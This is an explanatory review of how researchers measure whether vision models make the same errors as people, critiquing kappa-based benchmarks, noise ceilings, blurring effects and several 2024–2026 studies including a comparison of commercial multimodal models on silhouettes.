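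The average τ between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88. The paper defines τ as the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. If there are no ties, an average of 0.88 therefore means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order and about 6% swapped places. With 52 models, that is about 80 swaps among 1,326 pairs. The paper interprets 0.88 as an 88% chance that a pair is concordant, which does not follow from its own definition.

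The broad ranking is thus more stable than Klein and colleagues' reading of τ suggests, although the order of models with similar scores remains uncertain. They conclude from the overlapping intervals that the benchmark does not resolve the differences between models. Requiring that intervals not overlap is a rather strict test, because the difference between two scores can be statistically reliable even when their intervals overlap slightly. Since all the models classified the same images, a more direct test would calculate the difference between two models' scores in each resample and check how often it changes sign. Some pairs with overlapping intervals would probably pass this test.

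The intervals may be too narrow in another respect, because the procedure resamples images but keeps the same four people, a small sample for estimating how much humans in general agree. The bootstrap also doesn't correct for accuracy mismatch. It shows that the gap between people and models is larger than sampling noise from the images would produce, but some of that gap may still come from people having more similar accuracies.

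### Brain-Score and division by human agreement

Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain. Its behavioural tests include κ on the model-vs-human images. For each condition, Brain-Score divides the κ between the model and people by the κ between people. A model with a κ of 0.2 scores 0.5 if the κ between people is 0.4, and 1 if it is 0.2.

Dividing by human–human κ puts easy and hard conditions on a common scale, but it also carries the uncertainty in the human figure into every model's score. If a model has a κ of 0.10 and the measured human–human κ is 0.20, the model's score is 0.50, but it would be 0.67 if the human figure were 0.15 and 0.40 if it were 0.25. Dividing by a smaller number also makes differences between models larger, so conditions in which people agree little gain influence over the final average. Brain-Score treats human–human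 κ as a ceiling but, as with correlations, it is not a strict upper limit.

To check the ranking, Klein and colleagues first reversed the division to recover each model's original κ. Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual images, which the ordinary bootstrap needs, so they used the copying model to simulate answers that would produce the recorded κ. The simulation also required each model's accuracy, which they lacked, so they used the midpoint of the mathematically possible range.

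Among the 30 models with the highest κ, a version of CLIP came first. The intervals for the rest were so wide that any of the others in the top ten could have been second. These intervals depend on the assumed accuracies and are less certain than those for model-vs-human. When Klein and colleagues assumed the lowest possible accuracies, the intervals were narrower, and they regard these narrower intervals as a lower bound on the true uncertainty.

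### Whether observers give the same wrong answer

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second measure, misclassification agreement, because κ doesn't account for which wrong answer each observer gave. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers chose the same wrong category, beyond chance, on the images they both got wrong.

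The formula is the same as for κ, but it is applied to the categories the observers chose. The observed agreement is the share of joint errors on which the two answers are identical. The expected agreement is the sum, over all categories, of the product of two proportions: the share of joint errors on which the first observer chose that category and the share on which the second observer did.

Suppose two people fail on the same 20 pictures of bears, and each calls ten of them dogs and ten cats. By chance, they would give the same answer on ten of the pictures, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they give the same answer on 16, their misclassification agreement is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.6. A model that fails on the same 20 pictures but calls every bear a truck has a misclassification agreement of 0 with either person.

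Xu and colleagues calculated both measures for pairs of observers on 14 of the benchmark's image sets. Many pairs scored high on one and low on the other. Pairs with high κ but low misclassification agreement mostly came from heavily distorted images, where both observers had low accuracy and tended to get the same images wrong but give different wrong answers. The opposite pattern was most common when accuracy was high. On average, agreement was highest between models, lower between people, and lowest between models and people. This ordering was clearer for κ than for misclassification agreement, perhaps because people were guessing on many of the hardest images.

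Misclassification agreement has its own weakness, because accurate observers rarely misclassify the same image. If two observers are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, both would misclassify only about one image in 400. The measure therefore works best alongside κ, on images that are difficult but still recognisable.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on the 14 image sets. They grouped the conditions by how far each distortion lowered human accuracy, leaving out those where people did no better than chance. They then divided the average of each model's κ and misclassification agreement by the human figure for the same condition. No model came close to human–human agreement on this combined score.

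The ranking of the models depended on how hard the images were. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on mildly distorted images, but less on severely distorted ones. Models trained on both images and text did well on both. Averaging over all levels of distortion, as the 2021 benchmark does, would hide this reversal.

The size of the gap between models and people also depended on the measure. For three distortions that Xu and colleagues examined closely (blur, low contrast and the removal of coarse detail), models often failed on mildly distorted images where people succeeded, and people had a higher κ with each other than with models. Several models nevertheless came close to human–human misclassification agreement, meaning that when a model and a person both failed, they chose the same wrong answer nearly as often as two people did.

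## How blurring images halved the measured gap

CLIP's κ of 0.281 with people was the highest on the 2021 benchmark. Making models larger did not obviously help, since ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, reached 0.26. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) then reported 0.31 for Imagen, a Google model that produces images from text, and suggested that its training as a generator might be the reason. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler explanation, which was that Imagen had received smaller, less detailed copies of the images. When fine detail was also removed from the images given to an ordinary classifier, it scored higher than Imagen.

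### Why Imagen seemed more human-like

Most image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn to choose a label for an image. Imagen learns to produce images, so Jaini and colleagues needed a way to get labels from it. They added random noise to a test image and had Imagen reconstruct it for each of the 16 categories, using a prompt that named the category, such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the category whose reconstructions came closest to the test image as Imagen's label.

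Imagen also classified the cue-conflict images by shape rather than texture 99% of the time, a figure known as its shape bias. People averaged 96%. Two other generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, reached 93% and 92%, higher than every discriminative model in the comparison.

Jaini and colleagues proposed that noise was a large part of the cause. Imagen is a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, and noise hides fine texture more than overall shape. They tested this idea by adding similar noise to a ResNet-50's images during both training and testing. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its κ with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 0.56 to 0.43. With noise in training only, κ was 0.24. The test therefore supported noise as a cause of shape bias, but gave little reason to think it caused Imagen's high κ.

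Since the nineteenth century, scientists have debated whether people recognise objects partly by using an internal model of how the world produces images. If Imagen made human-like errors because it was a generator, that would hint that people do use such a model.

Wolff and colleagues pointed out that Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every image to 64×64 pixels for Imagen, a step that had received little attention. Classifiers like CLIP typically take 224×224 images. Shrinking and blurring are both low-pass filters, which keep low spatial frequencies (broad shapes and gradual changes) and remove high ones (fine textures and sharp edges).

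### The test with shrunken and blurred images

To test this explanation, Wolff and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available relative of CLIP that has no generative part. They altered only the test images. In one version they shrank each image to 64×64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The version that scored best used a blur width (σ) of 2.5 pixels.

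| Observer | κ with people | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's κ above Imagen's, so Imagen's κ is no longer a reason to credit generative training. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from giving OpenCLIP less detail rather than giving Imagen more. But the results for the other two generators are also consistent with an effect of image resolution. Stable Diffusion received images of 512×512 pixels and Parti 256×256, and their κ values were 0.26 and 0.23, no better than CLIP's.

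Shape bias is harder to explain by the shrinking of images to 64×64, because Stable Diffusion and Parti reached 93% and 92% without it. Something else must cause their preference for shape, and it may contribute to Imagen's as well.

Blurring halves the gap if the starting point is Imagen, which was 0.12 below the human figure of 0.43, while OpenCLIP with blurring is 0.06 below it. OpenCLIP's own gap fell from 0.15 to 0.06 as its figure rose from 0.28 to 0.37. That rise is better established than the exact fraction of the gap that remains, because the human figure comes from only six pairs of people for most image sets.

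Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as people's, and a mismatch in accuracy limits κ. The closer match probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Imagen and the version of CLIP that Jaini and colleagues tested both had an accuracy of 0.71 but κ values of only 0.31 and 0.28. It may explain part of the gain, though, since a model can match people's average accuracy and still differ more from them in individual conditions.

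In most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested, κ also rose under mild blur and fell again when the blur became too strong. When the images instead kept only fine detail, accuracy dropped sharply and κ was low.

### The learned filter

Wolff and colleagues also searched for the best possible filter. They divided each image into its spatial frequencies and used an optimisation procedure to set how much of each frequency to keep, without changing the network. They optimised the filter to make OpenCLIP right or wrong on each image, whichever would raise its κ with people. With the resulting filter, which kept mainly low frequencies, OpenCLIP reached a κ of 0.38.

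This score needs more caution than the others. Wolff and colleagues fitted the filter's 12,544 adjustable values on all of the benchmark's images, fewer than 12,000, and held none out for testing. They penalised complicated filters to limit overfitting, but 0.38 still measures how well a filter can fit these images and responses, and the κ on new images could be lower. The gain over a simple blur is only 0.01. They also chose the strength of the blur on the benchmark, but adjusting a single number can fit much less noise.

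### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

Wolff and colleagues use the contrast sensitivity function to explain why blurring would make a network's errors more like people's. This function describes how faint a pattern of stripes people can detect, depending on how fine the stripes are and how quickly the pattern changes. With unlimited time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. In a brief flash, their sensitivity shifts towards broader stripes, and the visual system behaves more like a low-pass filter.

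Participants in the benchmark saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues took a formula that Donald Kelly had fitted to human measurements in 1979 and adapted it to that duration and to the benchmark's image size. The Gaussian blur that best approximated the result had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same value that maximised κ. The comparison gives most weight to low frequencies, which carry most of the contrast in natural images, so it is a weaker test of how well the blur matches the adapted formula on fine detail.

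They then filtered the images with the contrast sensitivity function itself and got a κ of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur's score. This is the most persuasive result in the paper because the filter's shape came from separate experiments on human vision and nobody had tuned it to the benchmark.

People and networks had received the same image files, but a person who glimpses an image takes in less fine detail. Some of a network's correct answers, and some of its errors from misleading texture, depend on detail that people barely saw. Researchers should therefore make the two inputs as equivalent as they can before they attribute a gap in κ to strategy. For OpenCLIP, blurring the images removed more than half of the gap. The eye's filtering still counts as part of a person's strategy under the 2020 paper's broad definition, but researchers can imitate it in one step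 without changing how the network recognises objects.

The link to human vision is only a likely explanation. Blurring also removes textures that networks rely on too heavily, which might bring their errors closer to people's even if the blur did not match the eye. A natural test would be to show people the images for longer and check whether the best blur becomes weaker. Wolff and colleagues did not try this because people would make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors would be random lapses, and people would have time to move their eyes.

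Benchmarks can also change a model's input by accident. Brain-Score pads the model-vs-human images with grey to give all its images a standard visual size, which shrinks the picture itself. Brain-Score's κ values therefore differ from those from model-vs-human.

### The highest κ that any answers could reach

With the best models at 0.37 or 0.38, it matters how much higher κ could go. Wolff and colleagues calculated this by setting aside the question of how a model would work and looking for the sequence of right and wrong answers that has the highest average κ with the people in the benchmark. Trying every sequence would be impossible, but a rearrangement of the formula makes the search easy. If p is the accuracy of the sequence, q the accuracy of one person, and r the share of images that both get right, then:

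κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

Once the number of right answers is fixed, p is fixed as well, and the only thing that still depends on the choice of images is r. Each image then adds a fixed amount to the average κ, and it adds more if more people got it right. The search works as follows for each condition:

1. Choose a number of right answers, starting from zero.
2. Rank the images by how many people got them right, with a small adjustment for differences in accuracy between people.
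3. Mark that number of images from the top of the ranking as right and the rest as wrong, and calculate the average κ.
4. Repeat for every possible number of right answers and keep the sequence with the highest κ.

An invented example illustrates the result. Four people each get 120 of 160 images right, and every pair has a κ of 0.33, as in the earlier example. All four are right on 80 images, three on 32, two on 24, one on 16 and nobody on 8. The table gives the five sequences that treat all images in each of these groups alike.

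| Images the sequence gets right | Accuracy | Matches with each person | Matches expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those all four people got right | 50% | 120 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Those at least three got right | 70% | 136 | 96 | 0.63 |
| Those at least two got right | 85% | 136 | 108 | 0.54 |
| Those at least one got right | 95% | 128 | 116 | 0.27 |
| All of them | 100% | 120 | 120 | 0.00 |

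The best sequence is right where most people were right and wrong where most were wrong. It reaches 0.63, although no two people agree at more than 0.33, because it leaves out each person's individual errors. It is slightly less accurate than the people because it is wrong on the 24 images that split them evenly. Right answers on those images would produce the same number of matches but raise the accuracy, and with it the number of matches expected by chance.

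On the real benchmark, the highest attainable κ is 0.674, and the sequence that reaches it is right on 67% of images, compared with 72% for people. More accurate sequences have to be right on images that most people got wrong, so they share fewer errors with people as their accuracy rises. At 100% accuracy there are no errors to share, and κ is zero.

Wolff and colleagues plotted the best possible κ at each level of accuracy as a curve that no model can cross. A model on the curve cannot gain accuracy without losing κ. Model-vs-human scores models on both, so no model can get the best possible score on each. The blurred OpenCLIP is well inside the curve, so a better model could improve on both at once.

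They also believe that the formula is not the only cause of the trade-off, because a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. But if some human errors are lapses of attention, a model could use exactly the features that people use and be more accurate just by avoiding those lapses, and its κ would still be limited.

### Whether 0.43 is a ceiling

Wolff and colleagues call the human figure of 0.43 a noise ceiling, and also write that further gains would have to exceed it. A model can exceed 0.43 because, as the first section explained, it need not have the noise and quirks that lower agreement between two people. Wolff and colleagues illustrate this with one person who is always right, another who is always wrong, and a model that is right half the time. The model matches each person more often than the two people match each other, but κ is zero for all three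 pairs, so the invented example above is a better guide.

The name "human–human agreement" fits 0.43 better, because a model at that level could still improve.

The figure of 0.674 is a true maximum for these responses, but it is too high to be a realistic target. The sequence that reaches it was built from the same responses used to score it, so it fits the four people's random errors as well as what they have in common. In the invented example, a majority vote of all four people has a κ of 0.63 with each of them when ties count as wrong. If the vote comes from three people and the fourth is used only for scoring, κ drops to 0.38, much closer to the 0.33 between two people.

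The noise ceiling in the first section's sense, the best score a model could expect with new people, is somewhere between 0.43 and 0.674 on this benchmark. Voting with one person left out would give a more useful lower estimate than 0.43. Until someone calculates that estimate, a κ of 0.38 could be close to the ceiling or far below it.

### LAION-C and models that outperform people

The trade-off matters more as models overtake people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of images with six artificial distortions unlikely to appear in training data from the web, such as covering a photograph with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. The best model was right on 67.5% of images, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best person.

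κ between models and people ranged from 0 to about 0.4, though a figure caption in the paper gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues took these values as a sign that recent models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and were using different strategies. With accuracies of 67.5% and 47.0%, however, κ cannot exceed 0.60. On one distortion, a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the same model was right on 97.2% of images and people on 53.1%, which limits κ to 0.06. A model that went on improving there would look less and less human whatever its strategy.

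Li and colleagues' results with stickers are better evidence that models and people use different strategies. At the highest strength, the stickers hid about 92% of the object on average, and some models still answered correctly, probably by using what remained of the background.

The κ values also lack a human baseline. The 19 participants gave 11,400 responses, but each person saw a different set of images, so every image has only one human response. These data therefore cannot provide human–human κ, which requires two people's answers to the same image, or a measure of within-person noise. A model's κ of 0.4 could match human–human agreement on these images or fall far below it.

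The 0.43 from model-vs-human cannot substitute for the missing figure, because Li and colleagues used different images and showed each one for 2.5 seconds instead of 200 milliseconds. The model scores may not be comparable either. Li and colleagues compared each model with the combined list of human responses, whereas model-vs-human calculates κ separately within each condition. If they calculated κ over the whole list, some of the agreement would come from people and models both doing worse on stronger distortions. Two observers who are each right on 90% of easy images and 10% of an equal number of hard ones have a κ of 0.64 over the full set, even if their errors within each half are unrelated.

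A small change to the design would have provided a baseline. Each participant saw 600 images. If pairs of participants had seen the same images, the same amount of testing would have given nine human–human comparisons, but covered about half as many images.

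## Correcting for inconsistency within one person

The human κ values in the last three sections come from one response per person to each image, so within-person noise can keep them low even when people find exactly the same images hard. *Decision-margin consistency* (Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) proposed a measure that averages out this noise. On this measure, agreement between people was much higher than κ suggests, but agreement between networks and people was only slightly higher.

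### Two identical people with a low κ

Suppose two people name the objects in 160 images, 80 easy and 80 hard. Each person has a 90% chance of being right on each easy image and a 60% chance on each hard one. Whether one person is right on a given image doesn't affect whether the other is.

| Images | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 82% |
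| Hard half | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 52% |
| All images | 58.5% | 8.5% | 67% |

Both people have an overall accuracy of 75%, so chance would produce 62.5% agreement. Their actual agreement is 67%, which gives a κ of (0.67 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.12. Either person would also have an expected κ of 0.12 with their own answers on a second attempt, so the low score doesn't reflect a difference between them.

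Repeating the images reveals what the two have in common. When two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the Pearson correlation between their responses, with right answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0. If each person sees every image k times, we can correlate their shares of right answers instead:

correlation = k × 0.12 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.12)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives a correlation of 0.58 for 10 repetitions, 0.85 for 40 and 0.93 for 100. The correlation approaches 1 as the number of repetitions grows.

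A model without noise can have a κ above 0.12 even on single responses. For example, a network that is right on every easy image and wrong on every hard one has a κ of 0.30 with either person. A model's raw agreement with a person can also exceed that person's agreement with themselves. If that self-agreement is x in a task with two possible outcomes, the best achievable human–model agreement is between x and (1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2, a range used in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*. Here x is 67%, so the range is 67% to 79%. A model that is always right has the highest raw agreement, matching each person on 75% of the images, but its κ is 0.

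### How often people repeat their errors

Researchers measure within-person noise by showing each person the same items twice. Vision scientists call this a double-pass experiment, and *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the same method to word recognition.

Alvarez and Konkle ran a double-pass version of the 2020 edge-image experiment with 45 people online. Each person saw 80 of the 160 images twice. The images appeared for 50 milliseconds instead of 200, and people got 80% of them right, compared with 87% in the original.

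| Comparison | κ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A person's first and second responses | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Two people, one response each per image | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Two people, average of two responses each | – | 0.43 |

The κ of 0.31 between people nearly matches the 0.32 from the original experiment. A person's κ with themselves was only 0.54, so much of the disagreement between people is noise.

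The correlation between two rounds of responses is already the share of variance that repeats, as in the worked example in the first section, so the correlation of 0.55 means that noise accounts for 45% of the variance in single responses. Alvarez and Konkle square the correlation and conclude that up to 69% is noise, which is too high.

They also describe 0.54 as only slightly higher than 0.31, but the difference matters because self-agreement and agreement with the other person were equal for the two identical people above. Here, the correlations imply that about 0.33 of the variance is shared between people, 0.22 comes from individual differences and 0.45 is noise. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* (White and Burge, 2025) removes noise by dividing the correlation between two people by the square root of the product of their self-correlations. For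 the edge images, this gives 0.33 / √(0.55 × 0.55) = 0.60. Even with endless repetitions, two people's chances of success on each image would correlate at about 0.60, well short of 1.

The true figure could be higher. People saw both copies of an image in the same short session, and anyone who remembered their first answer may have repeated it. That would raise self-agreement and make individual differences look larger than they are.

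People may differ less on other tasks. *A normalization model of visual search predicts single trial human fixations* (2014) compared which object people looked at first when searching for a target, and found that agreement between two people was only slightly below self-agreement. In White and Burge's study, the two authors and a third person judged depth in 10,000 unique trials, each presented twice. Variation in the images had very similar effects on all three.

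Without repeated trials, a low human κ is hard to interpret. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), two groups of people had accuracies of 96% and 95% over 550 trials, with a κ of 0.163. That corresponds to about five shared errors, compared with one expected by chance. The errors they didn't share could be lapses of attention or real differences in what the groups found difficult.

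### How decision-margin consistency works

The measure is based on signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a comparison between noisy amounts of evidence. In the 16-category task, each category has some evidence in its favour, and the observer picks the one with the most. Alvarez and Konkle define the decision margin as how much more evidence the correct category has than the strongest alternative. The larger the margin, the easier the image. They reason that two observers who process images in similar ways should have large and small margins on the same images.

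A network's margin is easy to calculate because researchers can read its score for each category:

margin = (score of the correct category − highest score of any wrong category) / √2

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", its next choice. The margin is 2 / √2 = 1.41. If the picture showed a dog and got the same scores, the margin would be −1.41. Dividing by √2 turns the difference into a geometric distance from the line where the two scores tie, but doesn't affect a correlation.

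These scores can't be measured directly in people, so Alvarez and Konkle use the share of human responses to each image that were correct. Signal detection theory links this share to the strength of the evidence relative to the noise. Decision-margin consistency is the Pearson correlation, across images, between the network's margins and the human shares.

For human–human agreement, the procedure is:

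1. Split the participants into two equal groups.
2. Calculate the share of right answers to each image in each group.
3. Correlate the two sets of shares.
4. Use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate what the correlation would be with groups twice as large.
5. Repeat for every possible split and average the results.

Unlike κ, this correlation does not penalise a model for being more or less accurate than people. If a network is right on every image but has smaller margins on the ones people find hard, its κ is 0, but its decision-margin consistency can be high. This makes the correlation useful for the edge images, on which people averaged 87% and the networks 23%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows that κ cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) when two accuracies differ by d. For the edge images, that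 limit is 0.09.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of data. If someone has a 75% chance of naming an image correctly, ten repetitions will often give an estimate anywhere from 50% to 100%. Alvarez and Konkle found in simulations that the estimate came within five percentage points of the true value 95% of the time only after about 300 repetitions of a single image. They therefore pool responses from different people, and estimate that 20 to 40 participants are enough to rank images reliably by difficulty. They also recommend collecting at least two responses from each person to each item, so that researchers can measure the noise.

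### What changed in the 2020 data

Alvarez and Konkle reanalysed the cue-conflict, edge and silhouette experiments, using a set of networks trained on ImageNet. In all three, human–human agreement rose substantially and overtook network–network agreement, which also rose. Human–network agreement rose slightly. They concluded that the gap between people and networks is, if anything, wider than it appeared when measured by κ.

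The paper graphs these results but doesn't give the corrected scores as numbers. However, much of the human increase comes from averaging, and the size of that effect is predictable. Each experiment had ten participants. The table starts with the κ between two people in the 2020 paper. Its other values are estimates, not results from Alvarez and Konkle, and were calculated by treating that κ as a correlation and applying the Spearman–Brown reasoning.

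| Images | Two people | One person and the average of nine others | Two groups of ten | A perfect model of shared difficulty and the average of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Edges | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Decision-margin consistency compares two groups of people with each other, but compares a network with only one group. Averaging therefore removes noise from both sides of the human comparison but only one side of the network comparison. If a network correlated with each person at 0.32 on the edge images, the same as another person does, it would score about 0.51 against the average of ten people, while the human baseline would rise to 0.82. That gap of 0.31 would come entirely from the difference in averaging.

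The group comparison is therefore too demanding a test of whether a network resembles a person. A fairer baseline is the agreement between one person and the average of the others, which is about 0.51 on the edge images. A perfect model of shared difficulty would score about 0.91, so 0.82 is not the noise ceiling, although Alvarez and Konkle call it that.

The networks probably fall short of the fairer baseline too, at least on cue-conflict images. Their κ with people on those images was below 0.1 in 2020, and a slight increase would leave them far below 0.52. The evidence is weaker that the gap grew and that people agree more than networks do. The second finding comes from comparing averages of several people with individual networks, and averaging several networks would probably raise their agreement too.

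### Whether pooling hides individual differences

Among 45 people, the share of right answers to each image on the first viewing correlated at 0.937 with the share on the second. Alvarez and Konkle rightly take this as a sign that the group average is reliable. But a reliable average is weak evidence that individuals agree, as with Hönekopp's face ratings.

About 22 people saw each image. Averaging their responses leaves the shared variance at 0.33 but reduces the variance due to individual differences from 0.22 to 0.01. The variance shares estimated above predict a correlation of 0.94 between the average responses in the two viewings, almost exactly the observed figure, even though individual differences make up 40% of the stable variance in one person's responses.

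Alvarez and Konkle acknowledge that the average may not reflect any one person's decisions. They argue that modellers should explain what people have in common before individual differences, which are subtler and harder to measure. This order makes sense for building a model of human vision, but a pooled score cannot show whether a model falls within the range of human variation, because pooling removes most of that variation.

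Researchers can avoid pooling data across people if they collect enough from each person. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* estimates the correlation between a model's evidence and one person's evidence from how often their choices agree. This works best with many trials close to the limit of what the person can see. However, people may learn the images or adapt to them when trials are repeated.

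### Other assumptions

Alvarez and Konkle assume that noise does not depend on the image. If some images produce noisier responses than others, people will make more errors on them, and those images will seem to have smaller margins even when the average evidence is just as strong. This does not affect the margins of a network without noise, so they could differ from the human estimates for this reason alone.

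The share of right answers also becomes less informative near 100%. In a simple signal-detection model with two options, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% takes more than four times as much extra evidence as raising it from 50% to 59%. Two images that everybody names correctly both score 100%, even if one is much easier to recognize. Because a Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, this compression can lower a network's score even if it ranks the images as people do.

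Alvarez and Konkle also set aside the complication of response bias, a general preference for certain answers. In the 2020 experiment, each network's answer came from an averaging step. For the edge images, Qian and colleagues replaced this step with a classifier trained on the network's internal activity. The networks became more accurate and less biased towards particular categories, and κ between them fell considerably, so some of their strong agreement had come from a shared bias. Decision margins do not remove this problem, because two networks that both favour "dog" will both have larger margins on pictures of dogs.

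No replication or direct criticism of decision-margin consistency seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest independent evidence comes from Qian and colleagues, who decoded decisions about objects from recordings of two monkeys' visual areas. The average κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between a network and a monkey. This agrees with the finding that networks differ from primates more than primates differ from each other, but two monkeys allow only one primate–primate comparison.

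Researchers still use κ on single responses, sometimes alongside a correlation, as in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026). Newer models can be inconsistent too. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), researchers asked language models each two-choice question about invented words three times. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in the other, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The researchers took a majority vote of the three answers before comparing each model with people, which reduces the model's noise but not the noise in each person's single response.

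## Models above the average human pair in a 2026 test of visual grouping

On the overall κ scores reported so far, even the best models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with ten people on silhouettes of objects and found four commercial models that had a higher κ with people than the average pair of people had. The ten people also differed a good deal from one another, so the study can show how to place a model among individuals instead of comparing it with a single average.

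### Gestalt grouping and the four tasks

In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists such as Max Wertheimer described principles by which people organise what they see into wholes. One is similarity, which leads people to see dots of the same colour as belonging together. Another is closure, the tendency to complete a shape that is only partly there. Reading a chart depends on this kind of grouping, since a legend only helps readers who can tell which dots belong together. To test whether models that read charts group things as people do, Athreya and Malladi built four tasks from published human data.

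- **Silhouettes:** name the object in a black silhouette, choosing from 16 categories (80 images).
- **Colours:** pick the odd one out of three coloured marks (120 sets).
- **Counting:** count the differently coloured groups of dots in a scatterplot (40 plots).
- **Objects:** pick the odd one out of three photographs (500 sets).

κ can be calculated only for the silhouette task, because no other task has both a correct answer and responses from individual people. In the colour and object tasks, the human choice is the correct answer. For the counting task, the study had no human responses to individual plots, only earlier estimates that people can distinguish six to twelve colours.

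The silhouettes are meant to test closure, but they don't test it well because their outlines have no gaps to fill. The κ results are better evidence about recognising objects from their outlines than about Gestalt grouping in general.

### The ten observers and the 45 models

The silhouettes and responses come from the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, and the 2020 experiment used them too. The observers were nine women and one man, aged 21 to 37. Before the test they practised on 320 ordinary photographs, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. On the 80 silhouettes in the new study they averaged 71.9% correct, and individual scores ranged from 59% to 84%.

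Fifteen of the models are encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers but don't name what the image shows. To get an answer from an encoder, Athreya and Malladi made a prototype for each category from the other 80 silhouettes in the 2018 set, then chose the prototype closest to the test image. The remaining 30 models accept an image and answer in words, and their prompt listed the 16 categories. Seven of these are openly available, and the other 23 are commercial: eight versions of GPT-5, eight Claude models and seven Gemini models.

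The most recent versions tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published κ on these silhouettes for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.

### How the models scored

Athreya and Malladi compare each model with all ten people at once. If seven of the ten named a silhouette correctly, a model's agreement on that image is 0.7 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The average over the 80 images is the observed agreement in the usual formula for κ.

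| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.787 | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.738 | 0.315 |
| BEiT | 0.362 | 0.172 |

Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and 30 of those had a κ below 0.489. Across the 45 models, more accurate models tended to have a somewhat higher κ, with many exceptions (rank correlation 0.38), although the paper's title suggests that accuracy comes at the expense of human-likeness.

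With only 80 images, a few answers matter a lot. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed on four more silhouettes that all ten people named correctly, its κ would have been about 0.49, the same as the human average of 0.489. The 95% confidence interval for its actual κ includes that average, and Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people, not superiority. The top score among 45 models is also likely to be partly luck. The evidence for scoring above the human average is weakest for GPT-5.4 Pro, which exceeds it by only 0.004. The analysis also leaves out six silhouettes for which GPT-5.4 Pro gave no usable answer.

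Each commercial model answered once, with randomness set to the minimum where the company allowed it. The confidence intervals treat these answers as fixed. If a model would answer differently on a second run, its score is less certain than its interval implies.

### Human difficulty and the contrast with SigLIP

SigLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text, was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a much lower κ. Athreya and Malladi explain the difference by rewriting the formula. Let m be 1 on images the model gets right and 0 on the rest, and let p be the share of people who get each image right. Then:

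κ = 2 × covariance of m and p / (1 − expected)

A model's κ is therefore high when it succeeds on the images people find easy and fails on the ones they find hard. The correlation between m and p was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. By the Spearman–Brown reasoning in the last section, one person's answers should correlate at about 0.66 with the average of the other nine. SigLIP's answers therefore match human difficulty less closely than a typical person's do, while Claude Opus 4.6's match it more closely.

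The difference in accuracy between SigLIP and people explains little of its low κ. SigLIP could have reached a κ of 0.66 with a person of average accuracy, but its actual κ was 0.365.

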